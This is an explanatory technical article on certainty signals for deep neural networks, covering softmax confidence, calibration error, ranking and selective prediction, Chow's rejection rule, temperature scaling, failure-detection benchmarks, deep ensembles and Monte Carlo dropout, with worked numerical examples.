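# Per-prediction certainty signals as a way to make deep neural networks more reliable

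## What a certainty signal is and how it is judged

Deep neural networks are programs that learn to map inputs, such as photographs or medical scans, to outputs by adjusting a very large number of parameters on example data. A trained network returns an answer for every input, including those it handles badly. A certainty signal is a number or phrase that accompanies a single prediction and indicates how likely that prediction is to be right. Researchers study these signals under the name "uncertainty quantification". They hope the signals will help developers find a network's weak spots and help people who act on its outputs decide which ones to check. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives two typical uses, a diagnostic system that refers uncertain cases to a medical expert and a car that warns its driver to take over in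 conditions where its network is often wrong.

Whether that hope is justified is partly a question about the number itself and partly one about whoever receives it.

### From raw scores to a confidence

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive values that sum to 1:

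$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest softmax value. Suppose a network that separates cats from dogs gives a photograph logits of 4 for cat and 2 for dog. The exponentials are 54.6 and 7.4, their shares of the total are 0.88 and 0.12, and the prediction is "cat". The label would be the same at 0.51 or 0.99, so the 0.88 adds information. This largest softmax value is usually used as the classifier's confidence, which is a certainty signal between 0 and 1 that a reader should be able to take as the probability that the prediction is correct. *Generalized Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, 2023) lists two other common ways to reduce the softmax values to one number: their entropy, which is highest when all classes get equal values, and the margin between the top class and the runner-up (0.76 for the cat).

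Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −4 and −6 also give 0.88 and 0.12, although both raw scores are now low. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski et al., 2021) gives the example of a cat-and-dog network that is shown a bird. The bird's features fit "cat" poorly, but if they fit "dog" even worse, the network puts most of the probability on "cat". *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) makes the same point with a network that reads handwritten zip codes and is shown a bug splattered across the page. The scores for the ten digits must still sum to one, and no score stands for "none of the above". The paper adds that training rewards accurate outputs, so a prediction scored at 99.9% need not be more likely to be right than one scored at 95%.

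Such failures also occur on ordinary photographs. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The classifier EfficientNet wrongly labelled one "typewriter keyboard" with 83.14% confidence and the other "stone wall" with 87.63%.

### Intrinsic and post-hoc signals

If the plain softmax value is unreliable, developers can either build a better signal into the network or add one afterwards. An intrinsic signal is one that the model is designed and trained to produce along with its prediction. Signals computed or fitted after training are called post-hoc. Developers need control over training to build in an intrinsic signal, and doing so may affect the predictions themselves. Someone who has only the finished model can add a post-hoc signal, though fitting one often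 takes additional labelled examples.

Papers differ on where to draw the line between built-in and added uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty Quantification 360* (2021), which introduced an IBM toolkit of that name, uses "intrinsic" for methods designed to produce uncertainty estimates with their predictions, and "extrinsic" for methods that extract an estimate from a model that wasn't designed to provide one. Gawlikowski and colleagues use "internal" and "external", but only for single networks with fixed parameters that need one pass over the input. They treat ensembles of several networks and Bayesian networks, whose parameters are probability distributions, as separate families. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) keeps that scheme, while *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) adds a hybrid category for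 methods with components of both kinds.

The plain softmax confidence is a borderline case. It is intrinsic by the definition above, because the network computes it while making the prediction and training shapes it, and Gawlikowski and colleagues also discuss it among the internal approaches. Yet Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, list the maximum softmax probability among the post-hoc scores because anyone can read it off a fixed model without retraining. Rescaling the logits after training, as in temperature scaling, makes the result post-hoc under either classification. The infinitesimal jackknife, which estimates how a model's parameters would have changed under small changes to its training data, is harder to classify. It needs only one ordinary training run, so it looks like a post-hoc addition, but the IBM toolkit's designers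 grouped it with the intrinsic methods. Whether a signal is labeled intrinsic or post-hoc is therefore a poor guide to its quality, and the data and model access it requires matter more.

### Data noise and model ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain because the world is noisy or because the model has learned too little. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by comparing whether a flipped coin will land heads or tails with whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can resolve only the question about the word. Data noise ("aleatoric" uncertainty) is the part that remains however much data of the same kind is collected. Model ignorance ("epistemic" uncertainty) is the part that more or better training data could remove. According to He and colleagues, data noise includes sensor errors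 and tumour outlines on which radiologists disagree, while sources of model ignorance include small training sets, unsuitable network designs, and inputs unlike those in training.

The difference between data noise and model ignorance matters to anyone who can postpone a decision or gather more information, though Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that it may not matter to someone who must answer at once. *Uncertainty Quantification 360* advises developers to improve how the data are measured or represented when data noise is high, and to collect more data when model ignorance is high.

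A single probability cannot carry this distinction. Suppose one observer has verified that a coin is fair, and another has no idea of its bias and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Averaging over those possibilities gives the second observer a probability of heads of $\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = 1/2$, exactly the first observer's figure. To separate the two states one needs several opinions. Gillis and Trappenberg set out the standard calculation for $M$ networks, with $H$ for entropy and $\bar p$ for the average of their outputs $p_m$:

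$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{model ignorance}}$$

The last term, the mutual information, is the total minus the average entropy. If two networks both give a scan a 0.5 chance of showing disease, the total is 1 bit and the average entropy is also 1 bit, so all of it counts as data noise. If one network gives 0 and the other gives 1, the total is again 1 bit, but each network has zero entropy, so the whole bit counts as ignorance.

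The split depends on the chosen model, however. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two classes of points that overlap when the model uses one feature and separate when it uses a second. The overlap is irreducible noise for the smaller model. It disappears for the larger one, but that model needs more data to fit and so starts with more reducible uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even the coin could be predicted better than chance with full knowledge of its physical state. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) divides data noise into variation that a richer model could explain and randomness that belongs to the underlying theory.

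Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use these two terms for too many different quantities, and that the mutual information above can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty methods for language-model agents, cites experiments that also cast doubt on the distinction. Estimators of data noise detected unfamiliar inputs, which is supposed to be a test of model ignorance, about as well as estimators designed for that purpose. Likewise, estimators of model ignorance predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as estimators of data noise did. Reporting the two kinds of uncertainty separately therefore does not show that a network can distinguish them.

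Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision instead. They assign a loss to each possible mistake, find the action with the lowest expected loss under the model's own probabilities, and use that expected loss as the measure of uncertainty. This measure is the variance for squared error, the entropy for the logarithmic loss that most classifiers train on, and 1 minus the confidence (the largest probability) for a loss of 1 for every wrong label and 0 for every right one. All of these measures are subjective because they describe the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) tries to include the comparison with reality in the same sum through a bias term, whereas Bickford Smith and colleagues keep it separate. Both approaches still require checking the measure against outcomes.

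### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct predictions. Rudner and Toner explain it with a classifier that looks for disease in images of the retina. If it is calibrated, then half of the images to which it gives a 50% chance of disease are in fact diseased, and eight out of ten of those to which it gives 80%. For a confidence $c(x)$ attached to a predicted class, the requirement is

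$$P(\text{correct} \mid c(x) = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite test set has enough predictions at every exact value of $p$, so in practice researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence. For each bin $B_m$ they compare the average confidence with the accuracy, and they weight the gaps by the number of predictions in the bin. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

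$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

For example, a model makes ten predictions, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with a confidence of 0.6. Four of the first five are correct, and three of the second five. Confidence and accuracy therefore differ by 0.1 in the upper bin and by zero in the lower. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

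That figure is less reliable than its two decimals suggest. No count out of five equals 90%, so the upper bin would show a gap of at least 0.1 even for a perfectly calibrated model. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, a weakness that Gillis and Trappenberg note. If the lower five predictions had carried a confidence of 0.7 and four of them had been correct, the ECE with two bins would be 0.10. With one bin for all ten, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.8 and the ECE would be zero, because excess confidence in one half would cancel the shortfall in the other. Dong describes a variant that puts the same number of predictions in each bin, which helps because the confidences of neural networks tend to fall within a narrow range.

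A more basic limitation is that calibration describes groups of predictions. A model that gave the same ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.7, would be perfectly calibrated because seven of the ten are correct. Its ECE would be zero, lower than the original model's, but its confidences would be useless for deciding which of the ten answers to check. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, not just on average over all patients.

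### Ranking and selective prediction

Ranking ability is the property that the constant 0.7 lacks: how well a signal puts correct predictions above wrong ones. The common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For $n_+$ correct predictions $i$ and $n_-$ wrong predictions $j$,

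$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(c_i = c_j)\Bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first model has seven correct and three wrong predictions, hence 21 pairs. In eight pairs the correct prediction has the higher confidence, in ten the two are equal, and in three the order is wrong, which gives (8 + 5)/21, or about 0.62. A perfect ordering scores 1. The constant model scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

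Users feel ranking ability most directly in selective prediction, which means acting only on predictions whose certainty passes a threshold and withholding or referring the rest. For a threshold $t$, coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(c_i \ge t), \qquad \text{risk}(t) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}(c_i \ge t)\,\mathbf{1}(i \text{ is wrong})}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}(c_i \ge t)}$$

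Moving the threshold traces out the risk-coverage curve. In the example, answering everything gives a coverage of 100% and an error rate of 30%. Keeping only the five predictions at 0.9 reduces coverage to 50% and the error rate to 20%. The area under the curve summarises all thresholds, and lower is better. One can compute it by ordering the predictions from most to least confident and averaging the error rates for the first one, the first two, and so on up to all ten.

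| Measure | Model with 0.9 and 0.6 | Model with constant 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, all ten answered | 30% | 30% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Error rate, half answered | 20% | 30% |
| Area under risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 |

In the rows on answering half the cases and on the area, ties are broken at random and the figures are averages. A perfect ordering of the same ten answers would lower the area to about 0.06, so the first model's signal is useful but achieves only a modest part of the possible improvement. The Brier score in the last row is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. It depends on both calibration and ranking, and here it is slightly better for the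 model whose confidence helps rank its answers. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend reporting several measures, and in this table a developer who looked only at the ECE would pick the wrong model.

### When to refer

Selective prediction needs a threshold, and the costs of the decision supply one. Suppose an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing, and referring the input to somebody else costs $c$. If the confidence is the true probability of being correct, then accepting the model's answer has an expected cost of

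$$(1 - \text{confidence}) \times 1 + \text{confidence} \times 0 = 1 - \text{confidence}.$$

Referring a prediction carries a fixed penalty $c$, whatever the answer would have been, so referring is the better choice when 1 − confidence exceeds $c$. This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper, which theorists still use as the definition of optimal rejection. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), for example, derives rejection rules from ratios of probability densities and proves that one of them matches Chow's rule for every value of $c$. With two classes, confidence never falls below 0.5, so under Chow's rule no prediction is referred once the penalty for referral reaches half the penalty for an error.

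Suppose each error carries a penalty of 1 and each referral a penalty of 0.25. The first model in the example keeps the five predictions at 0.9 and refers the five at 0.6. One of the kept predictions is wrong, so the total penalty is 1 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.25, compared with 3 for accepting everything. The constant model refers all ten, because 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 is above the referral penalty, and its total is 2.5. If the referral penalty falls to 0.15, the constant model does better. It still refers everything, for a total of 1.50, while the first model still keeps its upper five, since 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 is below 0.15, and its total is 1.75. Ranking determines which predictions to refer first, and calibration determines how many to refer. The first model's signal correctly ranks the upper five above the rest but overstates their accuracy, so the model refers too few predictions.

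Calibration need not be perfect everywhere for this purpose. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that at a rejection cost of 0.2, it is enough to know that the probability exceeds 0.8, not whether it exceeds 0.88 or 0.96. But *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) says the underlying probabilities are hard to estimate, especially with deep networks. This simple rule also treats all errors as equally serious, while in medicine some are worse than others. Rudner and Toner compare a scan with a 0.1% chance of disease and one with a 30% chance. A classifier would label both healthy, but a doctor would probably order further tests for the patient with the 30% chance.

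### Four conditions for a more reliable system

The general argument for certainty signals is that a system with a fallible network becomes more reliable if a person or some other fallback takes over when the network's certainty is low. This argument depends on four conditions.

1. The signal tracks error: low values go with wrong predictions, and where a threshold depends on the numbers, the numbers are calibrated near it.
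2. The signal still tracks error on the inputs that the network meets in use.
3. The recipient acts on the signal properly.
4. The recipient does better than the model where the model is unsure.

A developer can check the first of these on test data with the measures above, but passing that check does not guarantee the second. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained on. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on San Francisco roads and then used in a Boston winter. Confidence that was calibrated on dry roads may not be calibrated on snow, and developers can prepare only for the shifts they foresee. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude from published benchmarks that calibration on familiar data is a weak predictor of behaviour under shift. This is a problem because warnings are most valuable when inputs are unfamiliar.

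The third condition concerns how the recipient acts on the signal. The recipient may be a program that applies Chow's rule without fail, but it is often a person, such as a doctor or a driver. The aim is then appropriate reliance, which means accepting the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification 360* warns that even a highly accurate estimate can mislead if it is presented poorly. Rudner and Toner expect interface design and user training to make a large difference, and they worry that displaying the model's confidence may create a false sense of security.

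The cost $c$ in Chow's rule includes the fourth condition. If $t$ is the cost of the expert's time and $e$ is the probability that the expert errs on the referred cases, then $c = t + e$, and referral is worthwhile only when 1 − confidence is greater than $c$. Because the referred cases are the ones the model is uncertain about, $e$ may be far above the expert's average error rate. In the ten-prediction example, the model gets three of its five uncertain cases right. A doctor who gets four right raises the total from seven correct to eight, but one who also gets three right adds only delay. Whether referral helps depends on why the model is uncertain. A doctor who knows a rare disease that was missing from the training data can correct the model's errors on it, but a blurred scan is just as blurred for the doctor, who may need a new image first. The reason for the uncertainty also matters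 when developers use the signal to decide what data to collect, because more examples help where the model has seen too few but do not remove noise inherent in the data.

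## An image classifier's own probability and its correction by temperature scaling

An image classifier's highest softmax value can serve as a certainty signal without extra computation, because the network already calculates it for every prediction. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this value was much too high in most networks of the time, and that dividing the logits by one well-chosen number removed most of the excess. Developers still use this correction, called temperature scaling, although some recent networks are underconfident instead.

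### Overconfidence in the networks of 2017

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues later found that a newer network was much less well calibrated than an older one. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. Its ECE was 16.5 percentage points (0.165 on the scale used earlier), compared with 4.9 for LeNet.

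The full study covered six image collections, including ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and several text collections. The ECE was typically between 4 and 10 points, both for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and for networks that classify documents. It was below 1 point on two easy datasets, the house numbers of SVHN and the news articles of Reuters. The networks misclassified only 2% and 3% of the test cases in these datasets, so confidence could exceed accuracy only slightly.

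Guo and colleagues looked for reasons for poor calibration by varying one design choice at a time. The ECE grew as they made a ResNet deeper or wider. It also grew when they added batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier, and when they reduced weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. They offered an explanation but did not claim to have proved causes. Training minimises the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. Once a large network labels almost every training image correctly, it can lower the loss further only by pushing those probabilities closer to 1, even if its accuracy on new images does not match them. In one run on CIFAR-100, the network's probabilities became less reliable late in training, and the log loss on test images got worse even as the error rate fell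 from 29% to 27%.

### One number fitted on held-out images

Temperature scaling takes four steps.

1. The developer trains the network as usual and then leaves its parameters alone.
2. The network processes labelled images that it did not see in training (5,000 of them for CIFAR-100), and the developer stores the logits.
3. An optimiser finds the single positive number $T$, called the temperature, that gives the lowest log loss on these images.
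4. From then on, the software divides every logit by $T$ before applying the softmax.

$$\text{confidence} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a network with three classes gives an image logits of 4, 2 and 0. Without scaling, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and the top class gets 54.6/63.0, or about 0.87. At $T = 2$ the logits become 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and the top class gets 7.4/11.1, or about 0.67. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence instead, to 0.98 at $T = 0.5$. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

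A short calculation shows what the optimiser looks for. Write $z_{ik}$ for the logit of class $k$ on held-out image $i$, $y_i$ for the right class and $p_{ik}$ for the probability after scaling. Setting the derivative of the log loss with respect to $1/T$ to zero gives

$$\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \sum_i \sum_k p_{ik}(T)\, z_{ik}.$$

The left side is the sum of the correct classes' logits, and the right side is what that sum would be on average if the scaled probabilities were true. Suppose 100 held-out images all have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and the first class is correct for 67 of them, the second for 24 and the third for 9. The average logit of the correct class is then 3.16. The unscaled probabilities give an average of 3.70, which is too high, while those at $T = 2$ give 3.15, so the optimiser would settle on a temperature very close to 2.

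Guo and colleagues obtained these results:

| Network and dataset | ECE before (points) | ECE after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53 | 1.26 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.85 | 2.02 |
| ResNet-50, 200 bird species | 9.19 | 1.85 |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 6.28 | 1.99 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48 | 1.86 |
| Text network, 20 News | 8.02 | 4.11 |
| Text network, Reuters | 0.85 | 0.91 |

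More flexible corrections did no better on the whole. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own factor, ended up with nearly the same factor for every class. Matrix scaling, which also mixes the logits of different classes, has so many parameters that it overfitted the held-out images and raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5 points. The networks were evidently overconfident in much the same way across classes, so a single number could correct this. But that number comes from the held-out images, which Guo and colleagues assumed resemble the images the network will classify later.

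### Why the order of predictions changes little

Temperature scaling changes the size of the confidences but has much less effect on their ranking, and with two classes it doesn't affect the ranking at all. If $d$ is the gap between the two logits, the confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-d/T})$, which rises with $d$ at every temperature. The predictions therefore keep their order, and the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve stay exactly the same. A clinic that refers the least certain fifth of its scans would refer the same scans as before. If it applied Chow's rule instead, it would refer a different number after scaling, because that rule compares the confidence itself with a cost-based threshold.

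With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the order of images by confidence, because confidence also depends on the logits of the classes below the top two. A second image with logits of 4, 2.2 and −6 has a confidence of 0.86 without scaling, just below the first image's 0.87. At $T = 2$ its confidence is 0.71, above the first image's 0.67. The higher temperature raises the probability of the third class in both images, but only in the first is the increase large enough to lower the confidence noticeably.

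Such reversals matter on ImageNet. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, measured 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from two public repositories. To their surprise, temperature scaling improved the AUROC of most of them. The models that gained tended to have fitted temperatures below 1, while those with temperatures above 1 tended to lose. Guo and colleagues devised the method for overconfident networks, which need a temperature above 1 and whose ranking it is therefore more likely to harm. Galil and colleagues also found that temperature scaling raised the ECE of some models, which is possible because the optimiser minimises the log loss and not the ECE.

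### Newer networks

The 2017 pattern, in which more accurate networks were less well calibrated, did not last long. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined how calibration related to accuracy in the leading image classifiers of the time and found that the most recent ones, notably those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. One design without convolutions is the vision transformer (ViT), which splits an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another.

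Galil and colleagues found almost no correlation between ECE and either accuracy or model size across their 523 models. Within a model family, the correlation was often strong, but it was positive in some families and negative in others. The best-calibrated model was a small ViT with an ECE of 0.5 points. Calibration and ranking were only loosely related, with a rank correlation of −0.44 between ECE and AUROC. Among 33 ResNets, models with lower ECE tended to have higher AUROC, but among 28 XCiT models, those with lower ECE tended to have lower AUROC.

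The networks differed most in selective prediction. One ViT reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of ImageNet images where it was most confident, and 95% on the top 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, did not reach 95% at any coverage. A smaller ViT had lower overall accuracy and a worse area under the risk-coverage curve than EfficientNet-V2-XL, but its accuracy stayed above 95% whenever it answered fewer than half the images. A developer with a strict error limit should therefore compare networks on the risk-coverage curve near that limit, because choosing by an average over all thresholds would select the wrong network.

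Galil and colleagues could not explain why some ViTs did so well. ViTs trained by other recipes did not share the advantage, and neither the amount of training data nor the use of altered copies of images accounted for it. Knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs, improved both AUROC and ECE more than any other training technique they compared, even when the imitated network was much worse on both measures.

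By 2025 the error had reversed direction in some of the most accurate models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with older ones and found that the recent models were systematically underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images but had an ECE of 9.4 points, while an older ViT with 81.8% accuracy had an ECE of 3.8. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6 points for ConvNeXt and 2.1 for the ViT, which removed the older network's advantage.

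Underconfidence is usually the safer mistake, because it sends too many cases to the expert instead of too few. It can also make a network look well calibrated by accident. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for the same classes, ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older models, as expected, but fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the recent ones. Hekler and colleagues explain that a shift in the data tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancelled the recent models' initial underconfidence. A temperature fitted on the original images removes that underconfidence and the safety margin it provided, and on heavily corrupted images EVA was worse calibrated after temperature scaling than before.

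For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks in which the test images differ from the training images in realistic ways, such as a new scanner in mammography or a new location for a wildlife camera. Some models started from random parameters, and others from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on very large image collections. The models that started from foundation models were consistently better calibrated, on both familiar and shifted images and with every correction method. This does not contradict the underconfidence of ConvNeXt and its peers, because Roschewitz and colleagues compared two starting points for a specialised classifier, while Hekler and colleagues compared generations of classifiers on ImageNet.

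### The plain score against purpose-built signals

Calibration can be corrected afterwards, so a more elaborate signal is worth using mainly if it ranks predictions better. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested whether such signals do so in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Four research communities had developed methods for detecting a classifier's errors, but each used its own tests and seldom compared its methods with the others'. Jaeger and colleagues tested the main methods on six datasets. They used images like those in training and images with several kinds of shift: unfamiliar varieties of a known class, such as a new breed of ape, corrupted images, and classes the network had never learned.

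Three of the signals came from specially trained networks. ConfidNet adds a component that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. DeepGamblers lets the network hold back part of its "bet" during training and uses the amount held back as a sign of doubt. DeVries and Taylor's method adds a separate confidence output. The simple baseline was the highest softmax value, either from a single pass or averaged over 50 passes with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network on each pass.

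Their measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve, given here as errors per 1,000 accepted predictions. The table shows some of the results for the convolutional networks. "Shifted" means unfamiliar varieties of known classes or, for the CAMELYON tissue images, changed conditions such as a different staining protocol.

| Signal | iWildCam (wildlife) | iWildCam, shifted | CAMELYON (tissue) | CAMELYON, shifted | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, shifted |
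|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 62 | 70 | 10 | 143 | 70 | 230 |
| Softmax with dropout | 53 | 66 | 7 | 151 | 67 | 217 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 144 | 5 | 132 | 73 | 232 |
| DeepGamblers | 101 | 89 | 4 | 218 | 90 | 376 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 96 | 100 | 34 | 282 | 91 | 241 |

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures, though some did better on particular tests. On familiar tissue images, ConfidNet and DeepGamblers halved the errors of the plain softmax score, and ConfidNet stayed slightly ahead of it on shifted images. DeepGamblers did best of all on the familiar images but fell well behind the plain score on the shifted ones, so a developer who tested only on familiar images could have chosen a method that does poorly when the images change.

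Earlier papers had reported methods that beat the softmax score, and ConfidNet shows how this could happen. Its inventors evaluated it with AUROC, which does not account for how many errors a network makes. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced ConfidNet's advantage over softmax with dropout on this measure. But training with dropout had also made the classifier more accurate, so there were fewer errors to detect. When they counted the errors that remained after filtering, softmax with dropout did better on both CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. Repeated dropout passes are not a dependable improvement, though. Galil and colleagues ran 30 passes on ImageNet classifiers, used the entropy of the averaged output as the signal, and found that it ranked predictions consistently worse than the plain softmax value.

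Rounding errors also lowered the plain score's results in some comparisons. If the top logit leads by 20, the softmax value differs from 1 by about two billionths, and the 32-bit numbers that most software uses store it as exactly 1. A lead of 30 is also stored as 1, so the two predictions can no longer be ranked. Such errors affected 82% of a ViT's predictions on CIFAR-10, and using 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95. Jaeger and colleagues recommend either using 64-bit numbers or applying a temperature before the softmax to keep the values away from 1. Temperature scaling can therefore improve ranking in a second way, although it only restores an order already present in the logits.

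The clearest exception to the softmax baseline's success is its performance on classes the network never learned. When a network trained on CIFAR-100 was tested with additional classes from another collection, TinyImageNet, the softmax score left 321 errors per 1,000. The highest raw logit, which keeps the overall size of the scores that softmax discards, left 270. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, softmax did better, leaving 70 errors compared with 88 for the raw logit. The raw logit is therefore better than softmax at detecting some kinds of novelty, but worse at detecting ordinary mistakes.

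### Good enough, or only untested?

One can read these results as evidence that the plain score is good enough. The classifier already produces it, fitting a single number usually calibrates it on familiar images, and methods designed to replace it do not consistently outperform it. It is also useful in absolute terms. The convolutional network for tissue images is right about 94% of the time on familiar images, so accepting all its answers there means 60 errors per 1,000. Ranking the answers by their plain softmax value lowers the average over all acceptance thresholds to 10.

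The usual benchmarks may resemble the training data too closely to expose the score's faults. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What classifiers know what they don't?*, made this criticism of earlier work, which had relied on small datasets and on test images with few or no new classes. They built an ImageNet-scale test that includes unknown classes and compared eight algorithms on it. Ensembles of ordinary classifiers and MIMO, a single network that contains several classifiers, performed best. Jaeger and colleagues tested many kinds of shift and found no consistent winner, so harder tests do not necessarily favour the elaborate methods they tried, which did not include ensembles.

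Jaeger and colleagues' own figures count against the favourable reading, because a signal can beat all its rivals and still let through far more mistakes than a hospital would accept. On the shifted tissue images, the plain score's average rose from 10 errors per 1,000 to 143. The measure combines accuracy and ranking, so part of that increase reflects lower accuracy rather than worse ranking, but the errors reach the user in either case.

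Rankings of architectures by calibration also do not transfer reliably between datasets. Hekler and colleagues repeated their tests on four medical collections (X-ray, ultrasound, skin photographs and retinal scans), the smallest with about 800 images. Convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers on all four, whatever their generation, although transformers had done best in the large ImageNet comparisons. Among models that answer questions about images in words, every general-purpose model tested in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) was overconfident on medical images, and larger models were no better.

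The evidence supports using the plain score as a baseline that any more demanding signal should beat, but developers should test it on images from the place where the network will be used before relying on it as a safeguard. If such images are not available in advance, Roschewitz and colleagues offer a partial remedy for a single network, which is to add a few unrelated pictures, such as the photographs of textures they used, to the held-out set used for the correction. This gave the most robust calibration under shift with every correction method they tried, and did so more reliably than newer methods designed for the purpose. It often worsened calibration on familiar images, so a developer has to decide which matters more. Their study and that of Hekler and colleagues concern calibration and do not settle how well the newest pretrained networks rank their own errors after a shift.

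## Disagreement among several networks, tested on shifted data

A single classifier gives one set of probabilities for each image, so its user cannot tell whether another network, trained equally well on the same data, would have given different ones. Developers can check by comparing several predictions for the same input. They hope that the training data determine the predictions on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, so that disagreement rises where a single network's softmax value is least trustworthy.

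### Two ways to get several predictions

A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design, each trained separately on the same data. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles as a source of certainty signals.

1. The developer gives each network its own random starting parameters and its own random order of training examples.
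2. Each network trains on the full dataset, independently of the others, with an ordinary loss such as the log loss.
3. For a new input, the software runs all the networks and averages their probabilities.

They recommend five networks. Random initial weights and random ordering of the examples together produced enough variety. Giving each network its own random resample of the data, a classic way to diversify an ensemble, made the results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten.

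Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting, and software normally disables it once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on when making predictions. The same input passes through the network many times, with different units switched off each time, and the software averages the results. In one demonstration, they trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and tested them on dates far beyond the data. The standard network, with dropout off, predicted an implausible value with no indication of uncertainty. Leaving dropout on still produced implausible values, but their wide spread showed that the prediction was uncertain.

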